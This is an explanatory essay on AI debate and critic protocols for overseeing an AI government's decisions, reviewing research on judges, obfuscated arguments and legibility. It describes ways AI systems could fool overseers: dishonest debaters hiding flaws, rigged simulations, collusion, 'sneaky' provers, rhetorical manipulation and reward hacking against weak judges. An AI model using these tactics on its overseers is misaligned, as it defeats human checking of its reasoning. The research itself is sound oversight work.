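An AI critic looks for flaws in an official rationale, and a human judge rules on its attacks. If one of 10,000 difficult judgments in a flood plan is wrong, a critic that points it out would save an auditor most of her time. The judge may know far less than either the critic or the AI that wrote the rationale, so the arrangement works only if recognising a flaw that the critic has pointed out is easier than building the argument or finding the flaw unaided. It often is easier, just as many people who could not design a bridge could see that a drawing gives two different lengths for the same beam.

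### From a single critic to a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still tell a good result from a bad one. In harder cases, they can judge the result only after another system points out its flaws.

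A single critic may be enough for many of these harder cases. Suppose the disability system refuses a claim because of a walking test result. The critic reads the letter and the file, and reports that the test took place before an operation that left the claimant worse. An official can check this in a minute by comparing two dates, while rereading the case would take half an hour. The letters are short, so a critic could examine all one million of them each year.

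But the critic can also be wrong or misleading. If a later test confirmed the result, for example, the disability system should be able to say so, and the critic should be able to reply. Irving and colleagues turned this kind of exchange into a zero-sum game called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. Both systems state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

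"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide a narrow question about passports, rather than compare everything about the two places. The first system can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because it committed to Alaska and Bali has already beaten that answer.

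The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides choose their moves well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and judge which is probably stronger. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

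"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test with images of handwritten digits and a program as judge. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly from six random pixels. In a second setup, an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 percent of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent if it could change its answer. A government that uses critics should therefore publish its rationale and commit to it before the critics begin.

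They also proved a theorem about how much debate could settle in principle. The judge in the theorem is a program that must finish in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the length of the question. Working alone, the judge can answer fairly easy questions. It can settle more if someone gives it a solution to check, and more still with each further round of attack and reply. With enough rounds and two perfect debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

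Counting primes shows how a slow judge can do this. Suppose one system reports that there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion, and its opponent disagrees. The first system must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent names one that is. They divide that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and test that last number. The same method would let a judge check a minute-by-minute simulation of a river over a year in about twenty rounds.

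Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and human judges aren't programs. The theorem shows that a judge's slowness doesn't by itself limit what she can oversee.

### Cross-examination

If the planning system can write out its whole argument, a single challenge can replace the rounds of halving. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse this procedure, which they call cross-examination. They measure its cost by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must read to decide correctly. Applied to the flood plan, it works like this:

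1. The planning system writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic either accepts the argument or names one step whose result does not follow from the earlier results it uses. It can also point out that the final result contradicts the plan's stated conclusion.
3. The judge reads the number of the step, the result written there, and the two earlier results on which it depends.
4. If the result doesn't follow, the critic wins. Otherwise the planning system wins.

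This works because the conclusion must be right if the starting facts are right and every step follows from the ones before it. A wrong conclusion therefore rests on at least one wrong starting fact or faulty step, which a good enough critic will find. If the planning system has made no mistake, the critic has no real error to report.

The judge needs log2(size) bits to read the number of the step, where size is the total number of steps, and three more bits for the three results, so the bound is log2(size) + 3. The flood plan's rationale has about 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, so she reads about 23 bits. For an argument a thousand times longer, she would read about 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that she can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, she must read at least log2(n) bits, and letting her choose at random what to read hardly helps.

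In the theorem, each step combines two yes-or-no values by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". A step in the flood plan might instead be a paragraph about how wet clay behaves that draws on a dozen earlier results. The planning system could break it into smaller steps, which would add little to the judge's work because doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. Even if she needs an hour to check the disputed step, that is far less than the almost nine years she would need for the whole rationale.

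### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a critic with unlimited ability that always finds the wrong step, but real critics have limits. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same model for both debaters, which makes them equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots.

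The critic must also be rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so the systems could collude on false statements that sound consistent. They concluded that the debaters must remain opponents.

The judge must be right about single steps. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and a dishonest system could steer the dispute towards a step where the judge has a firm but mistaken opinion. She may also have to rule on words she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one line of a very long proof in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. She can still check whether the line follows from three others that both sides accept, but the researchers admit that this may leave readers uneasy. An engineer would be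 better placed to judge the flood plan than a member of parliament.

Criticism also depends on correct starting facts. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the soil survey behind the flood plan is wrong, every step can still follow from it, and the critic can expose the error only if someone can produce better measurements. Critics therefore need the same access to files and outside evidence as auditors. A critic that sees only the rationale will also miss a pretext. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal workings, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute before the judge.

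A government would also need a rule for harmless mistakes. In the theorem, one wrong step defeats the argument, but in a real flood plan, a rounding error in the cost of gravel shouldn't stop the embankments. A sensible rule would let the planning system correct the step and rerun the plan, and count the attack as successful only if the recommendation changes. This would take more of the judge's time than the bound implies, because a critic may find many harmless errors before it finds one that changes the recommendation.

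### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic difficulty. They had tested debates with human debaters and judges on physics questions, such as how icebergs float, and had repeatedly changed the rules to stop the dishonest side from being evasive or ambiguous. The dishonest side could still win with what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

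For example, a fast test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest system claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can use the test to show that one of these statements must be false, but identifying which one requires finding a factor, which may be beyond even the best computers. The opponent will therefore probably challenge the wrong range.

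Barnes and Christiano also describe a recipe that a dishonest debater can use on ordinary questions. The debater picks a related sub-claim that would certainly or probably be true if its answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. It assumes the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, no single false assumption stands out, but the debater has collected enough of them to prove almost anything.

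They could find no reliable way for a judge to tell such an argument from an honest one. Either way, she sees a long, complicated argument, with one side saying that an error is unlikely and the other insisting that there must be one somewhere. The steps she checks are always right if the argument is honest, and almost always right if it is dishonest. If the flood plan contained one fatal error in a million steps, checking 100 random steps would miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000.

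An AI government could produce such a rationale without meaning to deceive anyone, by making a mistake that no critic can find. This makes it hard for the judge to set the burden of proof. If she requires the critic to name the faulty step, bad plans will pass, but if she lets the critic win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, it can defeat good plans too. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short enough, or robust enough against single errors, to be checked in this way.

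*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an early remedy for hidden errors in arguments. In its procedure, the honest side can win with limited computing power, provided that the systems write out the full argument in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because reasoning that is short in the form an AI system uses can become far too long when written out in human steps.

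### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) shift part of the burden back to the system that makes the argument. The planning system, or "prover", divides its case into parts. The critic, or "estimator", estimates the probability that each part is true. The planning system must then choose a part whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether that estimate is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until they reach one that a person can judge. If the planning system named the right direction, it earns points in proportion to the critic's error, and the critic loses the same number.

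Suppose the flood plan has one fatal error that neither system can find. The planning system divides the rationale into ten parts, then divides one of those into ten, and so on, reaching a single step after six divisions. The critic first calls the plan unsound and gives each of the ten parts a 10 percent chance of containing the error. The part the planning system picks is probably sound, in which case the critic's estimate is off by ten percentage points. At the next level the critic gives each part a 1 percent chance, and by the end its estimate for a single step is off by about one in a million. The planning system gains very little because it can't locate the error either.

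The same tactic works against some sound plans. If a plan needs every step to succeed, a dishonest critic can express a tiny doubt about each of a million steps, which together imply that the plan will almost certainly fail. The planning system can show only that each doubt is slightly too large.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest planning system only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts only slightly affect the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not safety. That is reasonable for training an AI system but less reassuring for a government,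 because people downstream may drown while a sound flood plan waits for approval.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it is more useful for a million disability claims than for one flood plan. It requires the critic to have somewhat more computing power than the planning system. The proof shows that a good critic exists, but its procedure for building one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces one. In July 2026 the paper's expanded team corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

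*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler choice. The planning system divides its claim into parts and says which of them are true. The critic can then either draw one part at random and continue the debate there, or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the planning system loses at once.

One example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the planning system lists 66 of them as correct and supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported or wrong, so a random draw from the 66 finds a bad one more than a quarter of the time. If the planning system lists only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would overturn the claim, and the critic would have to check all 50. The critic can win by pointing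 out this fragility.

The debate spares the judge even more checking when the argument has several levels. If each of the 99 parts rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Each run of the debate follows one path down and gives the judge one bottom claim to check. If the top claim is false and every level has the two-thirds majority described above, a run exposes the lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64. After 200 runs, the chance of exposing it is about 96 percent, and the judge has checked 200 claims instead of almost a million.

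This clearly improves on the 2025 protocol. The guarantee holds for each question, so it could apply to a single flood plan. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The critic doesn't have to know which parts are false, as long as it understands how the conclusion depends on each part.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. So when every step of an argument must hold, either a critic can find the faulty step or somebody has to check practically all of them. Officials could reduce the problem by requiring rationales with some redundancy, such as an embankment height that rests on three independent surveys and stays the same if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check formal proofs of the mathematical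 parts of an argument and debate to handle the less exact parts.

An argument may not need an opponent if its conclusion would hold even when a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two debating AI systems will really have equal ability and the right incentives, with one of them truthful. For arguments that meet this condition, they give methods by which a single AI system can prove its calculations to a judge who spot-checks the human judgments. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every computation, because some conclusions change if any one judgment is wrong.

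### What it costs to make reasoning checkable

All these procedures end with a person ruling on a step, so the steps must be readable. Training an AI system only to get right answers can make its steps harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

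The researchers then tried a game with a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process for several rounds. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions, although they played no part in the training. In a pilot test that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge.

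The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. A government that trained its planning system to satisfy an equally capable critic might therefore get rationales that no official could follow.

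The readable solutions were less often correct than those of the model trained for accuracy alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60 percent accuracy for the readable solutions and 80 percent for the others. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On their test, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a model trained in the ordinary game. However, they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing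 its proof.

The translator would be attractive to an AI government, but it would make pretext part of the design, because one system would decide where the embankments go and another would write reasons that had played no part in the decision. Someone who cares only about the quality of the stated reasons could accept this, but not someone worried about hidden motives. Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a persuasive solution was wrong, whereas a ministry has no known correct answer to check a flood plan against.

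Readability is also hard to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define it inconsistently, and that reasoning can seem coherent from one step to the next while skipping something only a strong model can fill in. A judge in a cross-examination should be able to reject a step for leaving too much out, even if its result is right.

### Forecasts and value judgments

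The theorems treat an argument as a computation that ends in questions with right answers. Much of a flood plan fits this description, including the cost totals and the flow of water through a channel of known shape. But the plan also depends on how much rain will fall, how many people will obey an evacuation order, and which districts deserve protection first.

Even the parts of a rationale that look most like computation are hard to check when they involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest system could choose the random events in a simulation so that each step looks plausible while the whole is wildly improbable. If every day of the wet season independently has a 70 percent chance of being dry, one simulated dry day is unremarkable, but 60 in a row have a probability of about one in two billion. A planning system could use such a run to justify a low embankment, and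 a judge who examined any single day would find nothing wrong. The critic would do better to attack a total, such as the season's rainfall, or to present another plausible run in which the town floods. Irving and colleagues caution that a dishonest critic could also use such counterexamples against reasonable forecasts.

Probability estimates also need a different scoring method. Suppose an embankment has a 98 percent chance of surviving the next major storm, and the planning system estimates 99.99 percent while the critic estimates 98. If the judge rewards whichever estimate was closer to what happened, the planning system will win 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano recommend a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real belief. Under a common logarithmic rule, the planning system would score about 0.02 points more than the critic if the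 embankment held and about 5.3 points less if it failed, so exaggerating would lower its average score. This works well for disability forecasts, which officials can compare with thousands of results. For the flood plan, the next major storm may be decades away, so the judge's own estimate would have to stand in for the outcome.

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a system that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. In the flood plan, a critic could argue that the available evidence does not show whether 60 or 90 percent of residents would leave when told to, and that the embankments must be safe in both cases. Ministers would probably find that more useful than a precise forecast.

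A judgement that weighs several kinds of evidence is harder to reduce to a dispute over one step. A hydrologist may trust a rainfall estimate because of old records, tree rings and long experience with similar rivers, none of which is enough alone. The planning system can summarise this evidence and let the critic challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this method works perfectly if the considerations simply add together, but they don't know whether it gives the right result in general. They say the procedure isn't working if, at the end of the debate, the judge's opinion still swings towards whoever spoke last.

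A value judgment may have no right answer for the judge to find. If the plan includes the claim that protecting 100 expensive houses matters more than protecting 300 cheap ones, a critic can't show that the claim is false as it could with an incorrect sum, and two honest judges may rule differently. More capable debaters would not remove the disagreement, and might only get better at appealing to a particular judge's sympathies.

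A critic can still make the choice visible. It can show that the ranking of districts follows from property prices, that the law requires the ministry to give equal weight to residents' safety, or that the same ministry used a different standard in the next valley. It can rerun the plan with people counted equally and report which embankments move. It can also expose vague language. Barnes and Christiano let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has developed since. If one copy of the planning system says that "adequate protection" refers to lives and another says that it refers to property, the judge learns that the term is being used inconsistently, which a minister's press office might never have admitted.

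## How well people and weaker AI models judge between AI critics

Somebody has to rule on a dispute between AI systems, however short it becomes, and the theorems assume that this judge is usually right. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and a less informed judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. A claimant reading a refusal letter is worse off because she can't question the system. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy is therefore a rough estimate of what a government would gain by adding a critic.

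### Judges who could not read the text

In the earliest successful experiments, the debaters had read something that the judge had not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people, most of them experienced student debaters, over two possible answers to questions about science fiction stories. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had matched to the story. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, in which a single person argued for one answer. Half the consultants had to defend a wrong answer, and these fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the key evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage (78 percent correct, against 80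 percent for consultancy), partly because the model argued badly for wrong answers.

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the advantage with AI debaters too. Human judges erred in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy and more persuasive consultants lowered it. If the same is true of governments, eloquence makes an AI administration more dangerous when it has no critic. But the result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right.

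Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early success may therefore have come from showing the judge evidence she lacked rather than from exposing bad reasoning. That would still be useful for disability claims, where an official rarely has time to read the whole medical file. It would help less with the flood plan, because few people can assess its steps even though anyone may read them.

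Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as an AI government would. In consultancy, where the system argued without an opponent, the judge was equally convinced whether the system had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the system, the judge accepted its wrong answers much less often, but was slightly less accurate when the system was right.

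### People who already have an opinion

People are more likely to have strong views about who deserves benefits than about a science fiction story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancies. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3 percent kept it. Judges with mainstream beliefs did clearly better with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

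Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a contested public question. Even so, its claims had answers that experts had checked against scientific papers, and a minister's choice between two districts has no such answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger test of prior beliefs, with 507 human judgments, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They picked ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In each part of the experiment, about half the participants held a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is more likely to accept a false statement about American aviation policy in the 1970s.

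Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within what chance could produce.

The gain is real but modest. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and that the number who were right rose from 38 to 53, a net change of 15 people. Random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time, so debate mostly brought accuracy up from below chance. Accuracy started that low partly because the researchers had recruited so many people with false beliefs. When they tested a separate group on a related statement that the debate had not covered, 58.4 percent answered correctly, which chance could also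 explain.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Of everyone who had judged a debate on the statement, alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 percent were correct. Of those in this group who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were correct. An administration could use such ratings to send doubtful cases to a second judge. But it should not assume the ratings are accurate, because Rahman and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident, especially when they felt most certain.

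Carro and colleagues then tested whether panels do better than individuals by combining the separate answers of people who had judged debates. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for human judges in the experiment. But the individuals in these groups were already right about 61 percent of the time after the debate, so most of the panels' improvement came from the debate, and weighting the votes added only about four points.

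Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes and became no more accurate, scoring 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Ten minutes is short, and the researchers call their panel results preliminary. Still, a ministry that wants several people to rule on a critic's objection has some reason to collect their verdicts separately before they talk.

### Rhetoric

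Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can win a debate for the wrong side. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had two AI systems argue, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and were not allowed to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four manipulations:

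- anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations;
- jargon that sounds professional but adds no substance;
- verbosity, meaning longer speeches with an additional supporting reason.

They applied each manipulation sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the person they thought guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer. On average, the manipulations moved judgments 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. An effect of that size would turn an even split among participants into about 59 to 41.

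The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment doesn't show which one a government should ban. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected for its persuasiveness, though a dishonest AI system would presumably select its rhetoric the same way.

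Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11 percent identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side were less likely to choose it (48 percent against 63), so training judges to recognise such tactics might help. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This doesn't prove that attention to evidence caused the better verdicts, since careful readers may both focus on evidence and judge more accurately. Even so, a form that makes the judge list the evidence for each side before ruling would be very easy to try.

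Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, a much larger difference than any of the manipulations made. Speaking order may not be the cause, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the first two may just have been easier to solve. Varying the order is an easy precaution in any case. Half the officials ruling on the flood plan could read the critic's objection before the official reasons, and half afterwards.

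Liu and colleagues told the AI systems which tactics to use, and did not test whether systems would discover them unprompted. Systems can discover such tactics when training rewards them for pleasing a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and let a weaker AI judge decide the rewards. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate, and the model solved more problems. However, the researchers warn that a critic trained without constraints may itself learn to exploit the judge. A government would have to watch for this in its own critics, which are also rewarded for persuading someone.

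### Weaker AI models as judges

No ministry could have a person judge a million disability letters, so it would be tempted to use a cheaper and better understood AI model for most of them. The results for AI judges are less encouraging than those for people. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight AI models. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

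Panels of AI judges didn't solve the problem, and seven judges were no more reliable than three. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, mainly because judges who were right switched to agree with those who were wrong. Discussion helped only panels of seven that mixed several models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

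Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give the best account so far of when an AI judge benefits from a critic. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged the solution. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and compared the results with those from a consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution. In three pairings the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more correct ones. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference.

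The successful pairings met two conditions that the others did not. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. One unsuccessful judge worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the testimony instead of checking the solution. Overworked officials could easily do the same. Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings, but a ministry could test for both before relying on a judge.

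They also found that further rounds of argument made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Dropping the replies would save a great deal of computing across a million letters. But these judges could see the whole problem. If the critic cites one walking test and the disability system has a record of a later one, the judge may learn of the later test only from the reply.

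Letting a judge check a few facts can be worse than letting it check none. In a 2026 experiment, AI debaters argued about invented countries, and the judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions of another model that had the source text. With no questions, the dishonest debater persuaded the stronger of two AI judges in 1.9 percent of debates. With one question it won 8.8 percent, with two 9.4 percent and with five 5.3 percent. With 20 questions it never won, although that test covered only 39 debates. Sometimes the fact-checking model wrongly rejected something the honest side had said, which better design might prevent. Other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted the rest of its argument, a mistake that people make too. An official with time for two checks should use them on the points that would decide the dispute.

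Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated AI models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games out of eleven. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, fitted curves to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point gap, even with intermediate models to help bridge it. They estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other games. Debate's higher figure is close to chance, because its judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing.

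A more hopeful result from the same work is that, in the main debate test, the judge's success rose with its own ability and hardly depended on the debaters' ability. This favours spending money on better judges. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other.

Another option is to make the AI systems less adversarial. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told two models to find the exact point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence and change their minds if the other was right. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were correct 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. The improvement comes largely from the two models agreeing on an answer, which the judge then nearly always accepts. Jiang and colleagues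 assume that the models are honest. That assumption may be reasonable for two systems advising a doctor, but an AI government needs critics because people can't assume that the AI systems involved are honest.

### From the experiments to a ministry

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the debaters sides and made each answer equally likely to be right. An AI government would choose its own answers and would probably be right most of the time, so a larger share of an equally accurate judge's reversals would be mistakes. Khan and colleagues measured a 12 percent error rate for human judges. Suppose a judge errs at that rate whichever side is right, 50 of every 1,000 refusal letters are wrong, and a critic must attack all 1,000. The judge would correctly overturn 44 refusals and wrongly overturn 114, so almost three quarters of the reversals would be mistakes.

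A critic that is free to agree does much better, even with the same judge. If it objects to 45 of the wrong refusals and 48 of the 950 sound ones, the judge would overturn about 40 of the wrong refusals and 6 of the sound ones. This is a reason to prefer the arrangement Elasky and colleagues tested, in which the critic decides whether to object. The critic would then need to be rewarded for agreeing with sound decisions as well as for successfully challenging bad ones.

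The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could score the judges. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate to help them improve. A benefits ministry could score its own judges in a similar way by planting known errors in a few hundred draft letters and counting how many the judges catch.

The texts were also short. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment wrote at most 600 words between them, and Liu and colleagues expected participants to finish in 15 minutes. The flood plan's rationale is too long to read that quickly. The human judges in these experiments also read an entire exchange and picked a winner without using cross-examination, so the experiments tested a looser procedure than the one the theorems describe. People may well be better at checking a single step than at choosing between two speeches, and an experiment on that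 would be more useful to a government than another one using detective stories.

The participants had little at stake. Those in the detective experiment earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for the right answer, and had no reason to want a particular suspect convicted. An official ruling on the flood plan would have more time and training, but she might also work for a minister who wants the plan approved or own a house in one of the districts. The debaters would also know her better. Carro and colleagues did not tell their AI systems what each judge believed, whereas a planning system that argues before the same dozen officials for years could learn what persuades each of them. Choosing the judges at random from a large pool would make that harder to learn.

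All the experiments measured judges against a right answer, so they can't show how well anyone would judge whether it is acceptable for a flood plan to rank districts by house values. Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. A ministry could still count how often its judges agree on such questions, but agreement among a dozen officials would not show that the people living behind the embankments accept the ranking.

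## Citizen assemblies as judges of official reasons

A citizen assembly, chosen by lottery from the people who live behind the embankments, could judge the flood plan's ranking of districts. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects such as abortion, drug policy and climate change. Governments usually ask assemblies what to do, but an AI government would need them to test reasons it had already given.

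The closest working model is the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. Oregonians can put a proposed law, called a ballot measure, to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures. The campaigns for and against it then make claims that few voters have time to check. The state legislature tried the review in 2010 and made it permanent in 2011. Each citizen panel spends up to five days on one measure and writes a page about it for the official pamphlet sent to every registered voter.

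### From the lottery to the official reply

An assembly begins with a stratified lottery, in which organisers draw names at random but adjust the final selection to match the population. *Oregon Revised Statutes 250.139* sets the size of a panel at 18 to 24 voters and lists residence, party, voting history and age as the main characteristics to match. Organisers can match only the characteristics they measure, and people who agree to spend a week on public policy probably like politics more than those who decline, whatever their age or party.

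For the flood plan, the legislature would also have to decide whose names go into the draw. Residents of the river basin know the river, but they may favour high embankments that the rest of the country pays for.

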